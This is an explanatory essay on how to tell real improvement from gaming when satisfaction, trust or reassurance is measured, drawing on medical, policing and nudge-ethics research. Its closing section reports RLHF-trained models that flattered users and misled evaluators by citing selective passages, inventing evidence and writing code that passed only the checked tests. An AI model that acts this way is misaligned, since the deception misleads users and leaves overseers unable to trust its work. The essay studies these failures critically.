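*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) looked for signs of harm in a national US survey that followed each participant for two years. The sample was 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. In the first year, participants said how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers divided them into four groups by satisfaction and compared the groups' use of health care in the second year. The researchers also tracked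 deaths among 36,428 of the participants over an average of 3.9 years.

They adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-reported health and earlier use of care, among other things. Compared with the least satisfied group, the most satisfied group had

- 8% lower odds of visiting an emergency department, although this could be chance;
- 12% higher odds of a hospital admission;
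- 8.8% higher total spending, and 9.1% higher spending on prescription drugs;
- a 26% higher risk of death, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 53%.

The researchers suggested that satisfied patients may receive more optional care, which has risks as well as costs. Another possible explanation is that sicker patients depend more on their doctors and like them more. But the most satisfied patients reported better health than the least satisfied, and the excess risk rose to 44% when the researchers excluded people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases.

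The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. *I can or can not get no satisfaction* quotes a response from Brenda Sirovich, who pointed out that the difference in deaths was much larger than the differences in care that supposedly caused it. Most unnecessary hospital admissions don't kill anyone, so one would expect 12% higher odds of admission to produce a much smaller increase in deaths.

Several of the same researchers studied the question again with a larger sample. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) followed 92,952 people, 907 of whom died within the two-year survey period. The researchers added their adjustments in stages to see whether differences in health explained the link between satisfaction and mortality.

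| Adjusted for | Odds of death, most satisfied quarter relative to least satisfied (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, income and other social factors | 0.91 (0.73–1.14) |
| The same, plus self-reported health | 1.57 (1.25–1.98) |
| The same, plus smoking, chronic diseases and use of care | 1.59 (1.26–2.02) |

Jerant and colleagues found a link between patient satisfaction and higher mortality only after adjusting for health. They took this as evidence against the critics' explanation that satisfied patients died more often because they were sicker, since the adjustment should then have weakened the link. The link appeared only in women, which they had not predicted and treat with caution.

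The pattern could also arise, though, because patients report their own health as well as their satisfaction. Of two women with equally serious heart disease, the more optimistic one might give her doctors a 10 and call her health "very good", while the other gives her doctors a 6 and calls her health "fair". The adjustment compares the optimistic woman with other people who say their health is very good, most of whom are healthier than she is. If she dies, it looks as though a satisfied patient has died unexpectedly. Enough people like her would produce a link between satisfaction and death even if satisfaction had no effect on care. One way to check would be to adjust for diagnoses and hospital stays but leave out self-rated health. The later of the published models added diagnoses and hospital stays but kept the self-ratings.

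In *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using different patients for the two measurements. They used insurance claims from one group of older Americans to estimate how much unnecessary care the patients of each of 100,743 primary care professionals received. They looked at eight services, including prostate cancer tests for men over 75 and early scans for ordinary back pain. The ratings came from a separate survey, with very little overlap between the two groups, so a cheerful patient could hardly affect both measurements.

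Professionals whose patients received more unnecessary care did not get better ratings. The only notable difference was that, where unnecessary care was most common, patients were more likely to report waiting over 15 minutes for an appointment. This is good evidence that doctors don't generally earn higher ratings by providing more unnecessary care. It doesn't show that doctors can refuse requests without displeasing patients. Jerant and colleagues cite their earlier finding that patients whose requests were denied were less satisfied, and a doctor may remember one angry patient better than an average over 258.

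Other research finds that good ratings tend to accompany good care. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a review, reports that better patient experiences are associated with better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and closer adherence to recommended treatment. Patients may judge some parts of care better than others. *Organization and Quality of Emergency Thoracic Surgical Care in Multidisciplinary Hospitals*, which surveyed 255 emergency chest surgery patients in Almaty, Kazakhstan, found that those who had complications were much less satisfied. Time to diagnosis had no clear effect, although a survey of this size could have missed one. Few patients know how quickly a doctor should have found the problem, but complications are hard to overlook.

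So the evidence supports Fenton's modest point, quoted by ScienceBlog, that patients should ideally be satisfied because their doctors guide them to the best care, but it doesn't justify telling hospitals that satisfied patients are in danger.

### Why is more trust not always better?

Patients who like their doctors are more likely to follow their advice, which helps them if the advice is good but puts them at greater risk if it is bad.

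The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a general argument of this kind in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and put it more bluntly in a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*. She thinks that more trust is the wrong aim, although politicians and companies often say that the public has lost trust and that they must rebuild it. In her view, people should base their trust on how trustworthy someone is. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him a great deal and would have been better off trusting him less, because his investment fund was an enormous fraud.

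O'Neill considers someone trustworthy if they are competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. It makes sense to trust a teacher to teach a class but not to drive the school bus. She also objects to the idea of rebuilding trust, because trust is something other people give. All an organisation can do is be trustworthy and give people evidence for judging whether it is. A shop that accepts returns without argument gives customers such evidence, because it would lose money if its goods were bad.

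Comfort can be worth having for its own sake. Trust can be comforting too, but its main use is to help people decide whom to rely on, and it does this badly if it doesn't match the reliability of those they trust.

Suppose a client who follows a financial adviser's recommendation gains 1 unit if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. The client breaks even if the adviser is right 80% of the time, so a sensible client follows the advice only if they think the adviser is right more often than that.

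| Adviser is right | Client first believes | After a trust campaign, client believes | Average result of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 90% | −1.00 |
| 95% of the time | 70% | 90% | +0.75 |

In both cases, the campaign persuades a client who would have ignored the adviser to follow the advice. The client gains if the adviser is good and loses if the adviser is poor, but a survey would record more trust either way.

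### When do people trust too little?

Raising a client's trust in a good adviser can be worthwhile. For example, people who distrust a reliable doctor may refuse a vaccine or put off a test, and an accurate account of the doctor's record could help them as much as a better treatment would.

Distrust can be reasonable and still do harm. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched the progress of syphilis in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became available. *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2018) estimated that after the study became public, older Black men used less medical care and their life expectancy at 45 fell by up to a year and a half. The estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on comparing men by how close they lived to Tuskegee. Men who had learned that government doctors had deceived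 people like them had good reason to be wary, but many of the doctors they then avoided could have helped them.

A campaign telling these men to trust doctors would have meant asking them to ignore relevant evidence. On O'Neill's view, hospitals would have needed to become trustworthy where they weren't, and then give the men evidence they could check. This is slower than a campaign, but it doesn't encourage people to trust bad doctors along with good ones.

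### Can the police make people feel safer without reducing crime?

Fear of crime is unpleasant but can be useful. *Functional Fear and Public Insecurities about Crime* (Jackson and Gray, 2010) found that about a quarter of surveyed Londoners who worried about crime took precautions that made them feel safer, and that neither the worry nor the precautions made this group's lives worse. Taking away their worry would do them little good and might put them at risk.

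Around 2000, many people in England thought crime was rising, although the main national survey showed that it had been falling since the mid-1990s. The government responded with the National Reassurance Policing Programme, which ran from 2003 to 2005. The police assigned officers to small areas, where residents could get to know them, asked residents which problems worried them most, and tried to solve those problems. The programme drew on the idea of signal crimes, which are incidents such as vandalism that affect how safe people feel more than their seriousness would suggest.

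Tuffin, Morris and Poole (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of the National Reassurance Policing Programme*, compared six of the trial areas with similar areas. They surveyed residents about their opinions and their experiences of crime at the start and a year later. The share of residents who thought the local police were doing a good or excellent job rose by about 15 percentage points in the trial areas and 3 in the comparison areas. The share who had been victims of crime fell by about 10 points in the trial areas and 5 in the comparison areas. Feelings of safety and perceptions of crime also improved more in the trial areas.

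The programme seems to have done more than reassure people. If the researchers had asked only about confidence and feelings of safety, they couldn't have ruled out that residents felt safer in places that were no safer. The evaluation still can't show how much of the change in feeling came from the fall in crime and how much from seeing officers more often. There were also only six trial areas, and they weren't chosen at random.

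How safe people feel doesn't always match changes in crime. The Police Foundation, a research organisation, evaluated foot patrols in Newark, New Jersey, in the 1970s and found that they had not reduced crime, but residents felt safer, tended to believe that crime had fallen, and took fewer steps to protect themselves. In Philadelphia, police who concentrated on repeat offenders reduced violent crime, but *Citizens' Reactions to Hot Spots Policing* (Ratcliffe, Groff and colleagues, 2015) found no noticeable change in how safe residents felt.

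Foot patrols in Newark reassured residents without reducing crime. James Q. Wilson and George Kelling argued in *Broken Windows* (1982) that the residents had not been fooled, because people fear drunks, rowdy teenagers and aggressive beggars as well as robbers, and the patrols had made the streets more orderly. If so, residents who misjudged the crime rate had still correctly noticed an improvement in something they cared about. It would remain unclear whether the patrols were worthwhile, particularly for the people the officers moved on.

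The value of the reassurance also depends on how dangerous Newark was. If residents had been taking more precautions than the risk justified, they could now go out more in the evening and lost very little. If their precautions had been sensible, the patrols made them less careful without reducing crime.

### Is security theatre ever justified?

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. He usually means it as a criticism, but *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defends some of it, using the example of hospitals that attach electronic tags to newborns so that an alarm sounds if someone carries a baby out.

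Schneier calculates that a baby in the United States had about a 1 in 375,000 chance of being abducted, while about 1 in 145 died in infancy from any cause. He concludes that the electronic tags hospitals put on newborns to prevent abduction mainly reassure parents, and that they are worth having because they are cheap and let parents relax when the baby is out of sight. He makes a similar argument about the tamper-resistant packaging that drug companies introduced after someone poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982. A determined poisoner could get around it, but people had become more afraid of medicines than the risk warranted, and the packaging brought their fear closer to the actual risk.

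In Schneier's view, security is both a reality and a feeling, and security theatre can be useful when people feel less safe than they are. It does harm when they already feel too safe, and it can also do harm by using up money that would have protected them from a more likely danger. A hospital would make this last mistake if it spent heavily on baby tags while neglecting infections.

This seems to conflict with O'Neill, because theatre doesn't give people good evidence. The parents correctly believe that their baby is very unlikely to be abducted, but partly for a bad reason, that the tag prevents abductions. It would be more honest for a nurse to tell them how rare abductions are, but some parents would presumably keep worrying, since a statistic doesn't always dispel a frightening image.

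A bad reason for feeling calm matters most if the facts change. If abductions became common, parents who were calm because of the tag would stay calm, while those who were calm because abductions were rare would have a reason to become more careful.

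## Which tests separate a legitimate change of view from gaming?

Parents who relax because of a baby tag have gained something, though the tag gives them a poor reason to relax. Judging such a case means asking both whether the target improved and whether the influence was an acceptable way to change what someone thinks or feels. A higher score is gaming if the target didn't improve. Even if it did, the influence may still be wrong, as when a hospital whose target is calm patients meets it by lying to them.

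Six tests help with these judgements:

- Accuracy: does the new view rest on true beliefs, and would it survive full disclosure of how it came about?
- Endorsement: would the person approve of the influence on reflection?
- Responsiveness: does the person still feel worse when circumstances get worse?
- Substitution: did the change of view take the place of a repair that somebody could have made?
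- Independence from measurement: would the actor have done the same if nobody kept score?
- Durability: does the gain last, and does it appear in behaviour or in other measures?

Every test gives the wrong answer in some cases. The accuracy and endorsement tests mainly help judge whether the influence was acceptable, while the responsiveness, substitution and durability tests mainly help judge whether the target improved. Whether the change is independent of measurement can raise or lower confidence, but it doesn't settle either question.

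### Is the new view accurate?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. In Noggle's 2025 version, the Mistake Account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or a choice made through weakness of will.

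The accuracy test works well for inflated waiting-time estimates. If the hospital explained afterwards that it adds ten minutes to every estimate, patients who were pleased because they thought they were seen early would lose their reason to be pleased. Patients given an honest estimate could learn exactly how the hospital produced it and still feel the same.

The test works less well for statements that are true but selective. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The figures are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients more often choose the operation when they hear the first. If accuracy only requires each statement to be true, the test allows the surgeon to use whichever figure gets the patient to consent.

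Noggle can answer this because his account also includes an ideal for attention. People fall short of it when they give too much attention to something that matters less to their choice. The surgeon can check for this by giving both figures. If the patient's view then changes, the earlier view depended on the wording.

Defenders of selective framing reply that surgeons have to frame the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man riding a packed subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

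Full disclosure can also be too strict a requirement. Suppose a friend chats to a nervous flyer during take-off to distract him. If she explained what she was doing, the distraction might stop working, but the flyer would have no new reason to fear the flight. The test should be whether disclosure gives a person a reason to change their view, not just whether it spoils the effect. Disclosure doesn't always spoil the effect, either. *Impact of Transparency on Nudge Effects* sets out two opposing predictions, that people who know about an influence will resist it to reassert their freedom, or that they will respond more favourably.

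A kind lie is a harder case. A driver trapped in a wrecked car asks a paramedic whether her husband is all right. He is dead, but the paramedic says that colleagues are looking after him, and she stays calm for the half hour it takes the crew to cut her free. The lie fails the accuracy test, yet it probably left her better off during that time. Failing the test therefore shows that a benefit depends on a mistake, not that the benefit is unreal, and someone then has to consider what other effects the mistake will have.

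### How much disclosure is enough?

The most detailed discussion of disclosure concerns nudges, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without removing any of them. For example, a cafeteria can nudge customers toward fruit by putting it at eye level and cakes on the bottom shelf.

Thaler and Sunstein adopt a publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government may not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, point out that this doesn't require the government to tell anyone anything. They separate four conditions that people call transparency:

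- the nudger would be able or willing to defend the policy openly;
- the nudger actually discloses it;
- a person could easily become aware of it;
- the person is aware of it.

Hausman and Welch, whom they quote, think the first condition is too weak and want governments to tell people about attempts to shape their choices, even if this makes the attempts less effective. A hospital could meet the first condition by preparing a defence of its inflated estimates in case a journalist called, while every patient still believed the sign.

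Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, adds a distinction between being open about a type of influence and being open about each use, or token, of it. A government that announces that it will use subliminal images has been open about the type, but no viewer can spot a particular image as it flashes past. In a cafeteria, by contrast, a watchful customer can see that someone has put the fruit in front. Bovens thinks it is enough that a watchful person can unmask each nudge. He doesn't think the cafeteria also needs a notice explaining the placement, partly because such techniques "work best in the dark".

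By this standard, a sign that overstates the wait is closer to the subliminal image. A patient can see that they waited 30 minutes instead of the posted 40, but waits vary, so being called early once doesn't reveal a policy of adding ten minutes. Only someone with records of many visits could detect the policy.

De Marco and Douglas also argue that people can resist some nudges without knowing about them. In their example, a company puts unhealthy snacks at eye level to sell more of them. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier. Patients can't protect themselves from a false estimate this way, because they have no view of their own about how long the wait will be. The less people know about a subject, the more they need someone to tell them how an organisation is influencing their view of it.

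### Would the person approve?

Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine. His doctor sends him text messages, he takes the medicine, and he is glad of the reminders. Luke already wanted to take his medicine before the messages, so his approval is good evidence that they helped him by his own standards.

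Approval matters partly because manipulation wrongly ignores people's own judgement. Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He objects that manipulation insults people's dignity and may lead them to choose what suits the manipulator. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, offers a similar definition but accepts that no single definition covers every kind of manipulation.

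An influence can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. In another of Sunstein's examples, Mary starts with a cheap Bronze health insurance plan with limited cover, and prefers it. In a parallel world, she starts with an expensive Gold plan and prefers that. Whoever sets the default can truthfully report that Mary is happy with it. Sunstein concedes that her approval doesn't show which plan is better, and suggests investigating her welfare directly or looking at what informed people choose when they choose actively. Her approval would still rule out a plan that she came to hate. But he admits that this is not entirely comforting, and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

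Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a person who prefers to remain childless but knows that adopting a child would reverse that preference. If the government nudged this person into adopting, they would be glad afterwards, so the nudge would pass a test based on their later judgment. Pettigrew thinks this verdict is plainly wrong. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, agree that the test gives no unique answer for such life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with either choice.

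Also asking people beforehand whether they approve would block the nudge towards adoption, but Pettigrew argues that this change doesn't fix the test in every case. Requiring prior approval can also rule out good influences. A woman whose depression has convinced her that all her friends despise her may see no point in therapy, and approve of it only once it has worked. One could instead ask what she would say if she had all the evidence and unlimited time, and made no errors of reasoning. Pettigrew understands Thaler and Sunstein's criterion this way. But Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that behavioural economics has found no stable ranking of options that this procedure could uncover.

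A better version of the test covers the influence as well as the result. Pettigrew notes that people can be glad of a choice without being glad that someone nudged them into it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) develops this idea for recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for each user. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing to enjoy mushrooms despite disliking them. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, and may welcome learning but object to manipulation.

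An earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues would penalise a recommender for shifting preferences "unnaturally", where a shift counts as natural if random recommendations would have produced it. Ashton and Franklin object that a user who wants to learn to love opera would welcome a shift that random videos would never cause. They suggest telling users how a recommendation might change them and asking for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see.

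They concede that a system could also set out to change the meta-preferences. This may be difficult, since they consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but they leave open how difficult. Adding another level of approval wouldn't help, because a sufficiently powerful influence could change that too.

The alternative is to look at how the change happened. Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement matters because a system that only served a user's existing tastes would also limit that person. One sign of a legitimate process is that people chose to begin it and could have stopped or turned back. Someone who takes a course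 on opera can drop out after a week, whereas Ruth, whose family confined her and taught her to expect nothing better, could not easily have left.

People's approval of an attempt to change their views counts most when the attempt couldn't have shaped that approval. A hospital could ask patients about its waiting-time signs before they see one, or ask people who have used departments with and without the signs.

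### Would the person notice if things got worse?

A placebo inhaler fails the responsiveness test because the relief could hide worsening asthma. But patients in the asthma trial could hardly feel the difference between the placebo and a real drug, so their feelings were already a poor guide to lung function. The test should therefore compare how people respond with and without the influence, to separate any insensitivity it causes from what was already there.

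The invented waiting-room formula shows a more awkward result. With the extra term for disliking the wait itself, it was

Felt state = 6 + 0.1 × (expected wait − perceived wait) − 0.02 × wait

Suppose the wait doubles from 30 to 60 minutes, and patients perceive it accurately.

| What the sign says | Felt state after 30 minutes | Felt state after 60 minutes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (patients expect 20 minutes) | 4.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
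| The true wait, updated each time | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Always 40 minutes | 6.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| The true wait plus 10 minutes | 6.4 | 5.8 | 0.6 |

A sign that always reads 40 leaves patients exactly as responsive as they would be with no sign, although it misleads them on an ordinary day. The accurate sign removes most of their response. If responsiveness were the only test, a hospital would have to prefer the sign that always reads 40 to the accurate one.

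The best reply is that patients can respond without getting upset. Those who read the accurate sign know that the wait is now an hour, and can complain, go elsewhere or ask for help. Patients who feel relief while their lungs are failing may neither feel nor know that they are getting worse. So a change of view should leave people with some way to notice a decline, such as a clock or a peak flow meter, even if they no longer feel upset.

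Sometimes a change of view is meant to make a person less responsive. Someone who has panic attacks may mistake every racing heartbeat for a heart attack, and therapy works partly by correcting that mistake. Once a doctor has ruled out heart disease, the patient loses little by ignoring a false alarm. Responsiveness matters when noticing a change would help someone do something about it.

### Did it take the place of a repair?

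It is usually easier to change what people think of a problem than to fix it. Suppose patients wait an hour because the laboratory sends its results in batches, and the hospital could halve the wait by sending each result as soon as it is ready. If managers put up a cheerful sign instead, it may comfort patients and still be a bad substitute for a shorter wait. If complaints then drop, the sign is an even worse substitute, because complaints might have forced the managers to fix the delay.

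People who feel better can themselves put off fixing the underlying problem. Someone whose breathing feels easier may not collect a prescription. Ruth, in the version where she talks herself out of wanting to teach, doesn't take a job she could have had. This is different from a hospital avoiding its duties and calls for a different remedy, such as telling the patient to keep taking the medicine.

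Applied strictly, though, the substitution test rules out too much, because money spent on anything could have been spent on something else. Suppose a clinic has £20,000 and can either cut two minutes from every wait or train its receptionists to explain delays. The training displaces a feasible repair, but patients who hate being ignored might sensibly prefer the training. If they do, it is the better improvement, and choosing it isn't gaming.

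One can answer this objection by asking what the people affected would have chosen at the same cost, had they known about both options. Patients would probably accept the trained receptionists but reject a sign put up in place of a laboratory change that would have cost nothing. It also matters who could have fixed the underlying problem. A nurse who reassures a frightened patient can't hire another doctor, so she isn't being kind instead of fixing the problem, though her hospital may still be using her kindness to avoid hiring.

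Those who change how people see a problem instead of fixing it have an interest in calling it impossible to fix, so someone else should check that claim. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh lacked clean water, which a government could supply. If officials had taught the women to be grateful for what they had, the officials would have been presenting a political choice as unavoidable.

### Would anyone have done it without a score?

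Staff who press patients to give a 9 would have no reason to do so if the hospital kept no score, so their conduct fails the test of independence from measurement. It may still pass the accuracy test, because the staff needn't deceive anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the same gap in accounts of manipulation as trickery, since nagging and peer pressure can be done openly.

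Motives also affect how people judge an influence. Sunstein reports wide public support for the kinds of nudges democracies have used, but finds that this support disappears when people are suspicious of the nudgers' motives. Their suspicion is a reasonable precaution, because someone who is paid according to a score has a reason to use any easy way of raising it, including ways that help nobody.

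A benefit can be real even if the motive behind it is selfish. Suppose a nurse starts explaining delays to patients only because her bonus depends on their ratings. If the explanations are true and her patients worry less and can plan their day, they benefit just as they would if she had acted out of kindness. Good intentions don't rule out gaming either, since a manager can sincerely mistake a fall in complaints for shorter waits.

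This test can therefore provide evidence of gaming but can't define it. The evidence is often easy to collect. If a practice began in the month the bonus was introduced, reaches only the patients who will be surveyed, and stops when the survey ends, it is probably meant to raise the score. An observer should then check whether the gain also appears in something the bonus doesn't reward.

Software shows the limits of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a chosen behaviour, such as buying a product. The algorithm may settle on methods that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether a system without intentions can manipulate. On Michael Klenk's account, manipulation requires no hidden plan, only that manipulators disregard whether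 their method reveals good reasons to the person they influence.

Without a score, such an algorithm would select nothing, so it fails the independence test whether it recommends a scam or a vaccine. It is more useful to ask whether a score closer to the target would have selected the same action. If a system rewarded for users' ratings and one rewarded for users' health would both recommend the vaccine, using ratings has done no harm in that case.

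### Does the gain last?

Bovens imagines someone lowering the vine for the fox who lost his appetite for grapes he couldn't reach. If the fox is soon eating grapes again, Bovens would hesitate to say that his preference had really changed. He applies the same reasoning to nudges. A diner who takes fruit only when it is at eye level, and ice cream everywhere else, hasn't really come to prefer fruit.

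The durability test is good at exposing changes that exist only in a survey, such as a dip in life satisfaction that one extra question can undo. Repeated reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder also fails the test, because the relief soon wears off.

Some worthwhile benefits are brief, so a gain only has to last as long as the problem. A child who watches a cartoon during an injection may be less frightened for two minutes, which is long enough. The benefit of a waiting-time sign has to last until a doctor sees the patient. The benefit of a treatment for depression has to last for months and show up at home or at work as well as on a questionnaire.

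A lasting change can also be bad, since indoctrination may last for life and affect everything a person does. Bovens notes that nudges that alter people's general preferences leave them less divided against themselves, but also change more of a person by means the person didn't choose. He also worries that repeated nudging could make people less able to look after their own interests, even if each nudge succeeds in the short run, though he considers this an open empirical question.

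Behaviour is useful evidence only if a real improvement would produce it. A person who comes to enjoy a slot machine may return to it every day for years. The change lasts and affects behaviour, but that doesn't show the person is better off. An independent measure has to measure the target, which here might include the gambler's savings.

### Six cases compared

The table applies the tests to six cases. The therapy is for the woman who thinks a silent friend despises her. A doctor presents the placebo inhaler as a drug. The inflated sign adds ten minutes to every estimate, and the chatbot tells a novelist that a weak manuscript is ready for publishers.

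| Case | Accuracy | Endorsement | Responsiveness | Substitution | Independence from measurement | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy that corrects a distorted belief | Passes | Usually passes, at least afterwards | Passes: a real rejection would still hurt | Passes: she may call the friend | Usually passes | Passes if she sees friends or returns to work |
| Open-label placebo | Mostly passes | Passes if the patient agrees freely | Unclear | Passes if it doesn't delay effective treatment | Usually passes | Doubtful: little evidence of lasting benefit |
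| Placebo inhaler for worsening asthma | Fails | Fails for most patients | Fails | Fails: a real drug is available | May pass: the doctor may mean well | Fails on lung function |
| Truthful waiting time | Passes | Probably passes | Weakens the feeling, but not knowledge of the wait | Depends on whether shorter waits were feasible | Usually passes: patients can plan | Passes if the calm lasts for the wait |
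| Inflated waiting time | Fails | Probably fails once patients know | Weakens the feeling and distorts the expectation | Often fails | Often fails | May fade as patients learn to discount it |
| Chatbot that flatters | Fails | The novelist may like the praise but not the policy behind it | Fails if the praise ignores quality | Fails: the novelist stops revising | Fails if ratings drive the praise | Fails when publishers read the manuscript |

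The open-label placebo mostly passes the accuracy test. It falls short because the usual explanation calls the placebo effect powerful, whereas Fendel and colleagues found a small average benefit. A doctor could fix this by describing the likely benefit as small, though that might also reduce the relief.

The inhaler and the chatbot are the two worst cases, and they fail for similar reasons. Both give people a pleasant belief about something they could still improve, and the belief makes them less likely to improve it. The doctor's good intentions don't change that, and neither would a five-star rating from the novelist, which would show only that the novelist liked the praise.

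### Which test should count most?

When a feeling guides a decision with serious consequences, the tests of accuracy and responsiveness should come first, because people need a reliable warning more than they need comfort. An asthma patient deciding whether to take medicine needs to know how well their lungs are working, and an investor deciding whether a fund is safe needs to know where the money is. A high rating or a grateful customer can't make up for failing either test.

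When doctors have investigated chronic pain and can't cure it, the pain itself is most of the harm. The patient's informed approval should then matter most, together with evidence that the relief lasts long enough to be worthwhile. Responsiveness still matters a little, since a new kind of pain could be a sign of a new disease.

Checking whether an explanation was substituted for a fix matters most when the same organisation controls both the problem and what people hear about it. A hospital can shorten waits or explain them, so outsiders should look at what it did about the waits before praising the explanation. The test is much less useful for judging a friend who explains the waits to a patient, because the friend can't shorten them.

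If an influence is strong or constant enough to change what people approve of, their approval afterwards should be treated as weak evidence that the change was legitimate. This applies to an upbringing like Ruth's in the oppressive version of her case, and could apply to software that adapts to a user every day. In such cases, better evidence comes from whether what people have learned is true, from outcomes the actor doesn't control, and from whether people can leave.

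The accuracy and endorsement tests conflict most sharply over kind lies. The trapped driver may later thank the paramedic for lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a comparable case, in which Irving manipulates Tonya to stop her returning to an abusive partner she has already decided to leave. Many people would think Irving was justified overall but still wish he had found an honest way to help. The same judgment seems right for the paramedic. The driver could have done nothing with the truth while she was trapped, and someone would tell her soon.

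A hospital could not use those excuses for a policy of telling kind lies, because its patients often have decisions to make and some would never learn the truth. Patients who knew about the policy would also have less reason to believe a doctor who correctly told them that a lump was harmless.

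## Do AI systems trained on human ratings improve their answers or the raters' impressions?

A chatbot can learn to flatter people without anyone intending it. Its developer may only have asked people which answers they preferred and trained it to give more like those. Developers rely on such ratings because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better.

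The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. The AI writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a separate program that learns to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score, r.
3. The AI writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Training then adjusts the AI so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

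The scores predict choices through the logistic function of the difference between them:

Probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have the same score, the predicted probability that a rater prefers one to the other is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference between scores, so the scores rank answers without showing whether any of them is good.

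As Wu (2026) explains in *Aligning to Illusions*, the formula treats people's choices as noisy signs of underlying differences in quality. But the reward model learns from whatever makes people choose one answer over another, and that may not be quality. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he read his sister's diary because he was worried about her, and asks what to do next. The chatbot's first answer is sensible but plain. Here are three possible changes to it:

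- It adds a useful step that the man hadn't thought of.
- It gives the same advice in a more confident tone, under neat headings.
- It gives the same advice and tells him he was right to read the diary.

If 73% of people prefer each new version to the plain one, the reward model scores each exactly one point higher, so training encourages all three. Only the first version gives better advice. The second improves the man's impression of the advice, and the third improves his impression of himself. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, an article on the limits of RLHF, similarly argues that flattering users by assuming they are right makes an AI seem more helpful.

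Ratings also improve answers. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, made up information about half as often as its predecessor GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have drawn only on a supplied text. Some of the gain may have come from another part of its training, in which it imitated answers that people had written. Still, raters usually mark down an answer when they can see that it contains an invented fact, which teaches the AI to invent less, but this correction fails when they can't tell that the fact is invented.

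### Did RLHF teach AI systems to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks that were hard to check. The models were small and are now several years old, so the experiments are best read as a record of earlier systems.

In one task, the AI read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the AI wrote a computer program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare approval with correctness before and after RLHF. The evaluators didn't know which version of the AI they were judging.

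For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two AI systems' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the AI for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
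|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained AI supported wrong answers by picking out favourable passages or making up evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and some passed the evaluators' tests while failing others. This is causal Goodhart, because approval rose for reasons other than correctness.

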